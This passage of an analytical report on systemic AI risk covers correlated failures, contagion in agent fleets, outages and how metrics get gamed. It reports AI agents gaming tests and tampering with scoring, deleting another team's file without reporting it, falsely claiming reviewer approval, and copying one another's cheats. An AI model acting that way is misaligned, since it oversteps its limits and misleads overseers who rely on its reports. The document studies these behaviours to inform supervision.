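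If a pump fails 1 percent of the time, two pumps that fail independently will both fail 1 time in 10,000. If β, the share of a pump's failures that come from a shared cause such as a flood, is 10 percent, both will fail about 10.8 times in 10,000. Adding a third pump lowers this only to 10.0, because a flood would disable that pump too. Keeping two pumps and halving β, perhaps by putting them in separate buildings, lowers it to 5.9.

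The model also shows that two arrangements with about the same variance can have very different chances of total failure. If the ten lenders had ten separate models and a β of 0.4, the correlation between any two would be almost exactly 0.4, so the variance would be about the same as it is now. But all ten would fail together one day in 250. Under the actual arrangement, all ten fail together only when A, B and C fail on the same day, which happens one day in a million. A supervisor should therefore ask for the chance of losing half the sector and the chance of losing all of it, as well as the variance.

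Assuming that a common cause disables every component is often too pessimistic, so engineers have extended the model to include causes that disable only two or three out of many. These extended versions need more data. The nuclear industry can estimate β from decades of pooled failure records, but nobody has comparable records for AI.

### A fleet of agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026) applies similar mathematics to a fleet of AI agents built on one model. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve System wrote it in a personal capacity. In their main example, a shock hits the shared model in 3 percent of periods and does one unit of harm per agent. Each agent's own mistakes add 0.15 units on average, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18 units.

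Nagaraj and Lee then look at the average harm in the worst 5 percent of periods, which banks call *expected shortfall*. In a large fleet the agents' own mistakes average out, but the shock is present in three of the five worst periods in every hundred. The expected shortfall is therefore 3/5 + 0.15 = 0.75, and adding more agents can't lower it. Without the shared shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

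Running every agent on a different model might not remove the problem, because agents also respond to one another. Suppose each agent's harm increases by 10 percent of its peers' average harm in calm periods and by 60 percent of it under stress. Even with no shared component, average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375 when the whole fleet is under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee that gives some reassurance about calm periods. Language models trading in a simulated market followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals. The rise in harm depends on models copying one another more under stress, which no experiment has yet tested.

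### The contagion threshold

For contagion, Nagaraj and Lee use percolation theory, the mathematics of how clusters form in random networks. If each agent has connections to *c* others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability *q*, a compromised agent passes it to about *b* = *cq* others. When *b* is below 1, outbreaks die out after reaching a few agents. When it is above 1, an outbreak may become large, and a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, where:

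*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

| Agents that each compromised agent infects (*b*) | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | no large outbreak |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

Near the threshold, a modest change in *b* can turn a local fault into the loss of a third of the fleet. Suppose each agent can reach ten others and an exploit works on one in five of them, so *b* is 2. If the fleet is split equally among three models and the exploit works on only one of them, *b* falls to 0.67 and the outbreak dies out. With the lenders' proportions of 60, 30 and 10 percent, an exploit against model A still has a *b* of 1.2 and could reach 19 percent of the whole fleet. The largest model's share therefore matters more for contagion than the number of models.

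*Segmentation* also limits the damage, by dividing the fleet into blocks that can't reach one another. When *b* is 2, splitting the fleet into 16 equal blocks cuts the largest outbreak from 80 percent of the fleet to 5 percent. The 5 percent limit is per starting point, so an attacker who gets into all 16 blocks can still reach 80 percent.

Nagaraj and Lee add that a compromised agent may ask another agent to do something harmful and give a plausible reason. Technical barriers don't stop this, and a request that persuades one model may well persuade others. If *b* is 0.8 for technical exploits and 0.4 for persuasion, each is below the threshold, but their sum, 1.2, is above it. Adding them is valid only if a persuaded agent also spreads the technical exploit. If it can pass on only the request, this fleet stays below the threshold.

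The exact threshold also depends on the assumption that connections are random. Real networks often have a few agents with very many connections, which can let an outbreak spread at a lower average.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee claim that detection can't reduce the system-wide risk of irreversible harm. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous payment in 50 percent of periods with a shared shock and 1 percent of the others. If three fifths of the worst 5 percent of periods have a shared shock, the average in those worst periods is 3/5 × 0.5 + 2/5 × 0.01 = 0.304 disastrous payments per agent. Better review afterwards doesn't change this average. Exposing only half the agents to the shock lowers it to 0.157, and removing every agent's power to make such payments would eliminate the harm.

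The claim follows directly from assuming that review happens only after the irreversible action. This is true of many payments today, but it is a design choice. If a bank holds large transfers for an hour, a monitor has an hour to catch them. Even without a delay, staff who notice the first disastrous payment may be able to stop the remaining agents before they make theirs. The result is most useful as a reason to measure how many irreversible actions agents can take immediately, and how much they could do before someone responds.

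All the numbers in these examples are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a supervisor may have seen a whole fleet fail only once, or never, so the most important probability, that of the whole fleet failing, is the hardest to estimate.

### Measuring capacity before a shock

One alternative to estimating these probabilities is to measure whether a society has the resources to cope. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt methods that disaster planners use for floods and epidemics. They sort indicators into three dimensions:

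| Dimension | What it covers | Sample indicators for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a society easier to harm | Internet use; share of businesses attacked |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding right after a shock | Incident response teams; how many users install security fixes |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce future risk | Training of specialists; security standards |

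Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, looking at the risks that people use AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. About 97 percent of Australians use the internet, and 30.5 percent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an average of 19.5 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. A reader could draw opposite conclusions from these last two measures, though both belong to the same dimension of the framework.

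Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether Australia's capacity was adequate because they had no target level or comparable scores for other countries. They did not attempt an overall score. Some of the proxies are weak, such as using the number of software developers on GitHub to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals. Much of the data was old, and a one-off assessment can't show whether capacity is growing or shrinking.

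The framework doesn't yet cover AI systems that fail together, although Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending it to AI failures in financial markets. For the ten lenders, vulnerability could be measured as the share of applications that depend on the most common model, coping capacity as the number of applications that officers can screen by hand in a day, and adaptive capacity as the number of lenders that have tested a second model. A supervisor could collect all three figures before a failure.

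### Two software outages

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that over 97 percent of its Windows software was running again, so the recovery took more than a hundred times as long as removing the cause.

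Gandhi and colleagues put the losses in Australia above 1 billion Australian dollars. Their figure is a forecast from a news article published three days after the outage. Reliable totals for such events are rare, because no one has to report how much business they lost.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted banks, games and messaging apps that had little else in common. Amazon traced the fault to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the directory that software uses to find one of Amazon's databases. Engineers had the database working again in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new servers until about 14 hours after the fault began. Some of the affected companies depended on the database only through another supplier.

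Neither outage began with AI, but an AI model that thousands of companies use through the same cloud service could fail in the same way.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US government order provided the clearest test so far of losing access to an advanced AI model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the trade site MarketScale.

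The government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The loss of function therefore lasted 19 days for Fable 5, but its depth depends on which function is measured. Access to the model fell to zero. The coding ability available to customers fell much less, because they could still use Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8. It scored 69.2 percent on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5.

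The amount of work people got done may not have fallen. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment. It compares people who had been using Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with other Claude Code users, and checks whether the difference between the groups changed when the first group lost the model and again when they got it back. It concludes that people did not get more work done with the higher-scoring model.

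This is good news about resilience, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few companies had had time to build much around it. The comparison could also miss a loss that affected both groups. Many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8 and may have made it slower for everyone. If both groups slowed down equally, the difference between them would not change, but the ecosystem would still have lost function.

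Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, show where some customers went. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in late June. Meanwhile, the share of GLM, the Chinese company Z.ai's family of models, rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The zero can't be right, since the same page's daily figures imply that an older GLM model had nearly 2 percent of traffic in early June. Z.ai also released a strong new model on 16 June, which would have attracted customers anyway.

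The comparison also depends on the starting week. By the same figures, Anthropic's traffic in late June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before it released Fable 5. Users had only just gained the model they lost, and this evidence suggests they mostly carried on with other models.

There is much less evidence about companies that had put Fable 5 into their products or operations. MarketScale reports that clients in finance and healthcare lost tools from their production systems without warning, but it does not quantify the damage. Three days after the order took effect, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had written a letter calling on the government to reverse it, arguing that it disarmed defenders. They were in a good position to judge, but that early they could only predict the harm. The consultancy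 Gartner advised companies to list every affected process and rank it by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on the model. Companies that had to compile this list after the withdrawal had not known how exposed they were.

An earlier ban had a similar result. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined the work of Italian programmers on GitHub when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, and less experienced users improved. But the ban lasted only about a month, and people relied on AI far less then than they do now.

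The order also shows that how independent two suppliers are depends on the type of shock. OpenAI's models run on different code and servers from Anthropic's, so a company that uses both is well protected against a software fault. But the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6, as *Quantitative Analysis* notes. Using two suppliers in the same country may therefore give no more protection against a legal shock than using one.

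### Testing for failures that haven't happened

A supervisor can't learn much about joint failures from past data. If a sector has used AI models for three years without a joint failure, the rate could still be as high as one a year, since at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none over that period. Thirty years without a joint failure would lower that upper limit to one a decade, but by then the sector would be using very different models.

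Hidden dependencies make the estimate less accurate. If models A and B fail independently, nine of the ten lenders lose their model on one day in 10,000. If both suppliers built on the same underlying model and that model fails, this happens on one day in 100. A supervisor who didn't know about the underlying model would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest looking for untracked sources of risk by predicting losses from the factors supervisors already track and comparing the prediction with losses estimated system by system. In their simulation, the known factors explained 95 percent of the variation when the list was complete, but 53 percent when it left out one hidden cause. A large gap shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it, because shared components, contagion and agents copying one another can all produce the same pattern. Identifying the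 source requires deliberate changes, such as restricting which agents can contact each other and checking whether losses still move together. The method also can't find a dependency that both estimates leave out.

A stress test estimates what would happen under a shock that hasn't occurred. Testing firms separately can overstate their resilience. Suppose the supplier of model B has spare capacity for two more lenders. Each of the six lenders using model A practises switching to model B on its own and succeeds. If model A then fails, all six try to switch at once and only two can. The sector keeps 60 percent of its function, although every lender had passed a test showing it would keep 100 percent.

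A stress test also covers only the shocks that somebody thought of. In May 2026, probably few companies had planned for the US government to withdraw a model three days after its release. Testers can instead specify the loss without the cause, for example by asking lenders to plan for 19 days without model A. Bank supervisors also use *reverse stress tests*, which start from an unacceptable result, such as losing half of all lending decisions, and look for the smallest shock that could produce it. At the ten lenders, losing model A alone would produce that result.

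These tests still assume that people will notice the failure. An outage sets off alarms within minutes, but a model that starts refusing creditworthy people may not. Lenders would then have no reason to switch to their fallback, however well they had rehearsed it. A stress test for this would have to give all the models the same unusual applications at once and record how long it took anyone to notice that the answers were wrong.

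### What financial supervisors propose to watch

The Financial Stability Board's work on AI focuses on dependence on outside suppliers, market correlations, cyber risks and weaknesses in models and their oversight. For suppliers, the main things to monitor are how critical the service is, how few companies provide it and how easily a firm could replace it. Criticality and concentration help to estimate how severe a loss would be, and ease of replacement helps to estimate how long it would last. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named similar concerns, including AI in banks' core decisions, AI in financial markets and disruption at AI suppliers.

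In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of all cloud providers named, and the top three model providers for 44 percent of all model providers named. The higher figure for cloud providers suggests that some firms with different models would still fail together if a shared cloud provider failed. But these shares are based on how often firms named a provider, so a bank that used a model to draft emails could count as much as one that used it to approve mortgages.

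Nagaraj and Lee would have each institution keep a register of the models, prompts, tools and passwords that its agents share, and recheck all the agents whenever the shared model changes. They would also monitor how much agents can do without approval and how long it has been since the last review. They would count two agents on different models as safer than two equally reliable agents on the same model.

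For the ten lenders, the most useful addition would be each fallback's spare capacity, minus what the other lenders plan to use. Each lender knows its own plan, and model B's supplier knows its own capacity, but someone would have to collect all the plans to discover that six lenders were counting on the same two places at model B.

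## How the measures can be gamed

If a supervisor ranked lenders by the spare capacity of their fallbacks, some lenders would train more officers, and others would count their existing officers more generously. Goodhart's law can take effect in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

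*Regressional* failure can happen without anyone cheating. Every imperfect measure contains some noise, so selecting the top scorers also selects for luck. Suppose officers catch 50 percent of planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between officers, and a supervisor tests each of them on 20 files. An officer who catches 16 scores 80 percent, but her true rate is probably nearer 64. A longer test would reduce this gap but not eliminate it.

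The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how large its errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when very large errors are common enough, continuing to raise a score can become useless for the real goal or even harm it. Suppose ten of 1,000 lenders have a reporting fault that adds 200 points to a score that otherwise can't exceed 100. Those ten would have the highest scores, so a supervisor who told every lender to copy the top ten would spread the fault.

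*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. In the earlier lending example with independent errors, moving from one model to two cut total harm from 140 to 104. A supervisor who had seen only those two cases might push for ten models. Almost no creditworthy applicant would then be refused everywhere, but 65 of the 100 bad risks would get a loan somewhere, and total harm would rise to 326. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as the pressure grows.

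*Causal* failure results from acting on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. Suppose lenders that explain their refusals receive more appeals and correct more mistakes. A supervisor who notices only that lenders with more appeals correct more mistakes might simplify every lender's appeal form. Appeals would rise, but applicants who didn't know why they were refused still couldn't show the reason was wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training another model to score well then produces longer answers that are no better.

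In *adversarial* failure, somebody with different goals games the measure. In a story that may be legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, a lender rewarded for every error it corrected could make more small errors to correct.

### The cheapest way to a good score

The easiest way to game a measure of human influence is to have officers sign decisions they haven't read. Signing the ten lenders' 10,000 decisions takes about 14 hours at five seconds each, while reading the files takes 500 working days at 20 a day.

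Timestamps easily expose the crudest version, since an officer who signs 1,000 decisions in a day can't have read them. But lenders can defeat this check by leaving files open on a screen. Planting errors in the files is a harder check to defeat. If an officer reads at least a tenth of her files and notices every planted error in those she reads, she has a less than 5 percent chance of missing 29 in a row. A supervisor would therefore need about 29 planted files per lender to conclude that hardly any files were being read. If each convincing file takes half a day to prepare, testing all ten lenders takes 145 working days.

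A lender can game a measure of collective correction by fixing small errors and leaving large ones uncorrected. Suppose it makes 950 address errors, each causing one unit of harm, and wrongly refuses 50 loans, each refusal causing 100 units. If it corrects every address and no refusals, it can report that it fixed 95 percent of its errors, although it removed only about 16 percent of the harm.

Small errors seem to dominate raw counts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported online, and an AI classifier rated 79 percent negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, but the mix shows how a company could close nearly four fifths of its cases without addressing any of the more serious ones.

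Weighting errors by harm removes most of this advantage, although someone then has to choose the weights. Finding the uncounted errors requires a random audit that includes refusals. If 50 of 10,000 decisions are wrongful refusals, an audit of 1,000 files will find about five of them and take 50 working days. Five errors are enough to show that the lender's records are incomplete, but too few to compare lenders.

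A supplier can inflate measured diversity by selling one model under several names. If five such brands split the market equally, the Herfindahl index comes out at 0.2, when the true figure is 1. The supplier can also add differences that don't matter, such as different wording in the refusal letters.

Giving the same difficult applications to all five brands and comparing their mistakes would expose this. Running the applications is cheap, but learning which refusals were mistakes may be expensive. If one in ten refused applicants would have repaid, finding 100 wrongful refusals would require lenders to grant 1,000 loans they would normally refuse, and 900 of those borrowers would default. Requiring suppliers to disclose their underlying models costs much less, but it relies on honest answers and misses unrelated models that make the same mistakes.

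A lender can game a resilience test by preparing for the drill instead of for a real failure. If it knows that the supervisor will switch off model A on the first Tuesday in May, it can bring in extra officers for the day. An unannounced test would expose this, but it would delay real applicants. A lender that receives 200 applications a day and can screen 40 by hand would leave 160 people waiting. If the supervisor withdrew the model from only 20 applications, nobody would have to wait, but the test would no longer show what happens when officers are overloaded.

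### Drift without intent

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observes that when several agents interact, they may exploit a measure's weaknesses by accident as well as on purpose. Competition can then spread whatever behavior scores well, without anyone planning it.

Suppose two ways of reviewing loan files earn the same score. Loan officers either read the file or glance at a summary, which their managers sincerely believe works as well. Glancing costs less, so the lenders that do it gain customers, and the ratio of their market share to everyone else's grows by 20 percent a year. If they start with 5 percent of the market, they have more than half of it after 17 years, without anyone lying and without any change in the sector's average score.

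Selecting for users' approval of chatbot answers, which is easy to collect, can cause the same kind of drift. Users in the Claude.ai study gave potentially disempowering conversations above-average ratings, so a product team that kept whichever version got the most approval could make the problem worse while believing it was serving its users.

Penalties for false records may deter deliberate gaming, but they can't deter managers who believe their own scores. Drift calls for regular checks that the score still tracks what it is supposed to measure, for example by repeating the planted-error test at lenders with excellent results.

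### When AI systems collect the data

Supervisors may well use AI agents to read the files, run the tests and grade the results. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately but said this could change, and it has. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents running on 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Agents cheated in 0.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

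Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

Suppose a supervisor has an agent re-examine 1,000 loan refusals, of which 50 were wrong. If the agent skips 0.8 percent of the files and marks them as sound, it still finds nearly all 50. If it skips 62.8 percent, it finds about 19. The rates might be very different in loan audits than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the direction of the error is worrying, because an agent that skips its checks makes the sector look better than it is.

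In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. Some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, which is worse than a reviewer approving work without reading it, because no reviewer had approved it.

Cheating can also distort the scores people use to compare models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent of tasks without cheating. Earlier audits found much less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3 percent of logs. People confirmed each case NIST reported, which prevents false accusations, but NIST warned that its search could have missed others.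 The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to count cheating in its own tests and treats its counts as lower bounds for the same reason.

Asking the models is not a reliable alternative. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models the institute tested took banned shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called this wrong less than half the time.

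Using many agents doesn't necessarily help, because they may copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. The cheating carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

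A supervisor that gave all its auditing agents a shared log, so they could learn from each other's mistakes, might therefore spread those mistakes instead. Separate logs would prevent this copying, but similar models could still make the same errors independently. A grader that resembles a lender's model may also mark that model's decisions too generously.

### Adding the scores together

With several imperfect measures, it is tempting to combine them into one number. The result then depends on how much each one counts. Suppose two countries' lending sectors have these scores:

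| | Human influence | Resilience | Equal weights | 40% influence, 60% resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector X | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| Sector Y | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

X comes first with equal weights, and Y comes first when resilience counts for 60 percent. Y overtakes X when the weight on human influence falls below about 45 percent, and the data give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that point. Changing the scale can also affect the ranking. Analysts often stretch each item's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. With equal weights, that would turn X's lead into a tie.

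Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents an index of *AI pluralism*, which is how much the people affected by AI can shape its objectives, data, safeguards and use. The index gives equal weight to participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. It rates AI developers only on public, dated documents, such as audit reports or records of how a consultation changed a decision, and gives no credit for statements of principle.

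The index has three scores because many items have no public evidence. The *evidence* score counts each unknown item as 0, the *known-only* score leaves it out of the average, and an upper bound counts it as 1. Suppose public documents show that a company follows two good practices and lacks a third. Its known-only score is 0.67, but it could raise this to 1 by hiding the evidence about the third. Its evidence score would stay at 0.67. Counting unknowns as 0 therefore removes the reward for hiding bad news, but companies could still raise their scores by publishing documents they don't follow. Mushkani acknowledges this problem and gives credit for outside audits partly to limit it.

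In the pilot, OpenAI came first with a known-only score of 0.32, based on evidence for about 40 percent of the items. Anthropic followed with 0.20, based on about 28 percent. If the evidence is spread evenly over the four parts, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so Anthropic could easily be ahead. Mushkani advises buyers to use the evidence score and to set minimum levels for each part, so that a company can't make up for having no accountability with excellent transparency.

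National rankings show how much such indices can differ. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared rankings of countries' readiness for AI. The average correlation between five of them was 0.47, and adding two more lowered it to 0.33. Estonia is 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index and 32nd in one from the media company Tortoise. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart. Some of this reflects the number of countries covered, which ranges from 36 to 183 and limits how low a country can rank. But even the parts of the indices on innovation and research, which are supposed to measure the same thing, had an average correlation of only 0.58.

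Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index". One aim of Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, for example, is to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. Levy Yeyati proposes an index with a common core of measures, to which each country adds others that suit its priorities. This would fit poor countries better, but a government could choose measures on which it already does well.

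### A date for the end of human control

Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) combines 12 public measures into a monthly score for how far AI has taken over. Zero is where things stood when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and 100 is the point at which AI would effectively be in charge. The weights are 32 percent for what AI does on its own, 22 for what it can do, 20 for how much people rely on it, 14 for the damage it has done, and 12 for money and computing power. In October 2026 the weighted scores added up to 45.9, and the publisher subtracted 5.4 points for AI rules in force, which left an index of 40.5.

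Equal weights would lower the score from 40.5 to about 37. When the publisher varied the weights by up to 10 points, 80 percent of the results fell between 37.8 and 43.5. The weights are arbitrary, but they matter less than the choice of what a score of 100 means. Somebody had to decide how many code changes by AI agents, or how many billions of dollars of spending on data centres, would amount to the end of human control.

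The publisher projects that this will happen in December 2031 if the pace of the last 12 months continues. Its monthly figures make it easy to try other periods:

| Pace taken from | Rise in the index | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| The last month | 0.8 | December 2032 |
| The last 6 months | 6.5 | May 2031 |
| The last 12 months | 11.5 | December 2031 |
| The last 24 months | 31.6 | July 2030 |
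| All 47 months | 40.5 | July 2032 |

The date is given to the month, but it changes by nearly two and a half years depending on the period chosen. Some of the rise may also come from changes to the index itself, since each measure is added when its data begin. The index jumped 3.5 points in January 2025, the month one new source was added.

The published figures also fit a rule that cuts the score by 30 percent when AI regulation is at full strength, and by proportionally less when it is weaker. If that is the rule and no part can exceed 100, the index could not pass 88 under today's regulation, and the date would never arrive. A dashboard such as *Tracking AI Influence* avoids these problems by showing its indicators separately, so nobody has to weigh lines of code against court cases.

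### Pressure on a ranking

The people who compile a ranking can tamper with it, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business index. The index scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed to move up. In the 2018 edition, China was about to fall from 78th to 85th. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, senior bank officials pressured the staff, who first worked out how China would rank if its score included Hong Kong's data, then changed several of the inputs to China's score, and China stayed in 78th place.

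The bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time. Its then chief executive denied any improper role. The investigation also found irregularities in the 2020 edition, including in Saudi Arabia's data, and the bank ended the index in September 2021.

The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but this moved it up seven places because many countries had similar scores. Rankings therefore create an incentive to make even small alterations. The successor, Business Ready, publishes separate scores for regulation, public services and efficiency, with no overall rank.

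### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to use several measures at once, which works best when faking one makes another worse. If lenders earn a reward for overriding their models more often, their loan officers can override at random, but a smaller share of the overrides will be justified. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that extra measures don't help if the same trick defeats all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop them from cheating.

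Adding measures can also reveal that the goals conflict. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of groups. It raised its score by making ever smaller groups, until the lower levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The researchers limited the number of levels and added another measure, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three criteria at once. They concluded that the conflict was built into the task. A supervisor might likewise find that human influence conflicts with speed.

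Graders need to be varied too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) predicts that search systems tuned to score well with one AI grader will do worse by other standards, and recommends using several measures alongside human judgements.

Keeping audits secret makes gaming harder, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that outsiders can't properly examine a system without knowing what it measures. A reasonable compromise is to describe the tests but keep the individual items private, as Gray Swan does so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders then have to trust that the items are fair.

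Secrecy also becomes harder to keep when a measure is reused. If staff recognise 2 percent of planted files, the chance that they spot at least one of 29 is 44 percent. After four rounds of 29, the chance is 90 percent, and staff may have learned what planted files look like. Manheim therefore recommends secret measures mainly for a single use, as with school exams that change every year.

Changing the test makes results harder to compare over time. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis rescores all the old models when it revises its index of AI models, as it did in September 2026. But a supervisor can't send new planted files to last year's officers. It could repeat some old files each year to link the results, but staff are most likely to recognise those files.

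Another option is to choose the weights after everyone has acted, so that nobody knows what to aim for. Manheim notes that this can look unfair and gives those who choose an opportunity for corruption. Doing Business shows that people may misuse the power to recalculate a result they dislike. Announcing in advance that a lottery will set the weights would still prevent people from knowing what to aim for, without letting anyone choose the weights.

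A supervisor can also reward lenders for passing a threshold rather than for getting the highest score, which reduces the pressure to push high scores even higher. But the threshold may become the new norm. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to measure those hours, they had a reason to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now work more than before.

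The strongest protection is to attach no reward or penalty to the score and use it only to find out what is wrong. A lender then gains little from faking the score, but it may also gain little from improving, and the arrangement may not last. England introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds to identify children who might have trouble learning to read. According to Manheim, it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. Lenders who expect the same to happen to their score have a reason to game it before anyone attaches a reward.

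## Who could act on the measures

A score with no reward attached is still useful if someone uses it to make decisions. For that to happen, someone must have the data, someone must have the authority to act, they must know in advance which scores call for a response, and the score must arrive while change is still possible.

The US food aid programme, with its state audits and 6 percent threshold, meets the first three. The federal government publishes each year's error rates about nine months after the year ends, but this delay matters little for payment errors, since a state can still improve the following year.

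The same delay could make a measure of human skill come too late to be useful. Suppose the ten lenders can manage without their models as long as they keep half of the officers who know how to judge an application by hand, and 30 percent of those officers leave each year. If a survey takes nine months to publish and a new rule takes another year, 46 percent of the officers counted in the survey will have left before the rule starts. To keep half of the original officers, the supervisor would have to act on a survey that still found 93 percent of them in their jobs.

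| Criterion | Who holds the data | Who could act | Thresholds in use | Would a reading come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence | AI companies have usage records and employers have override records | Regulators, one sector at a time | None | Only if someone tracks the trend before skills fade |
| Collective correction | Firms know their appeals, but finding missed errors takes an audit | Firms, regulators and courts | A few, such as the 6 percent limit in food aid | Often, because testers can run drills at any time |
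| Diversity | Suppliers know what they built on, but finding shared errors takes a joint test | Financial supervisors, indirectly | None | Yes, if it comes before firms build their work around one model |
| Resilience | Financial supervisors, from firms' records | Financial supervisors | Limits on how long a service may be down | Yes for an outage, less surely for a fault that nobody notices |

Resilience comes closest to meeting all four conditions. UK banks, for example, already have to set the longest disruption they could tolerate in each important service. Human influence is furthest from meeting them, because nobody has both the records and the authority.

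### What AI companies can see

AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use AI, and they can change or withdraw a model within hours. But each company sees only the use of its own systems. If a bank moves half the work it does with Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic records a drop in use and OpenAI records a rise, although the bank depends on AI as much as before. Anthropic would record the same drop if the bank gave that work back to its staff.

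Companies also earn more when customers depend on them, so they have little commercial reason to set a limit on that dependence and hold themselves to it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

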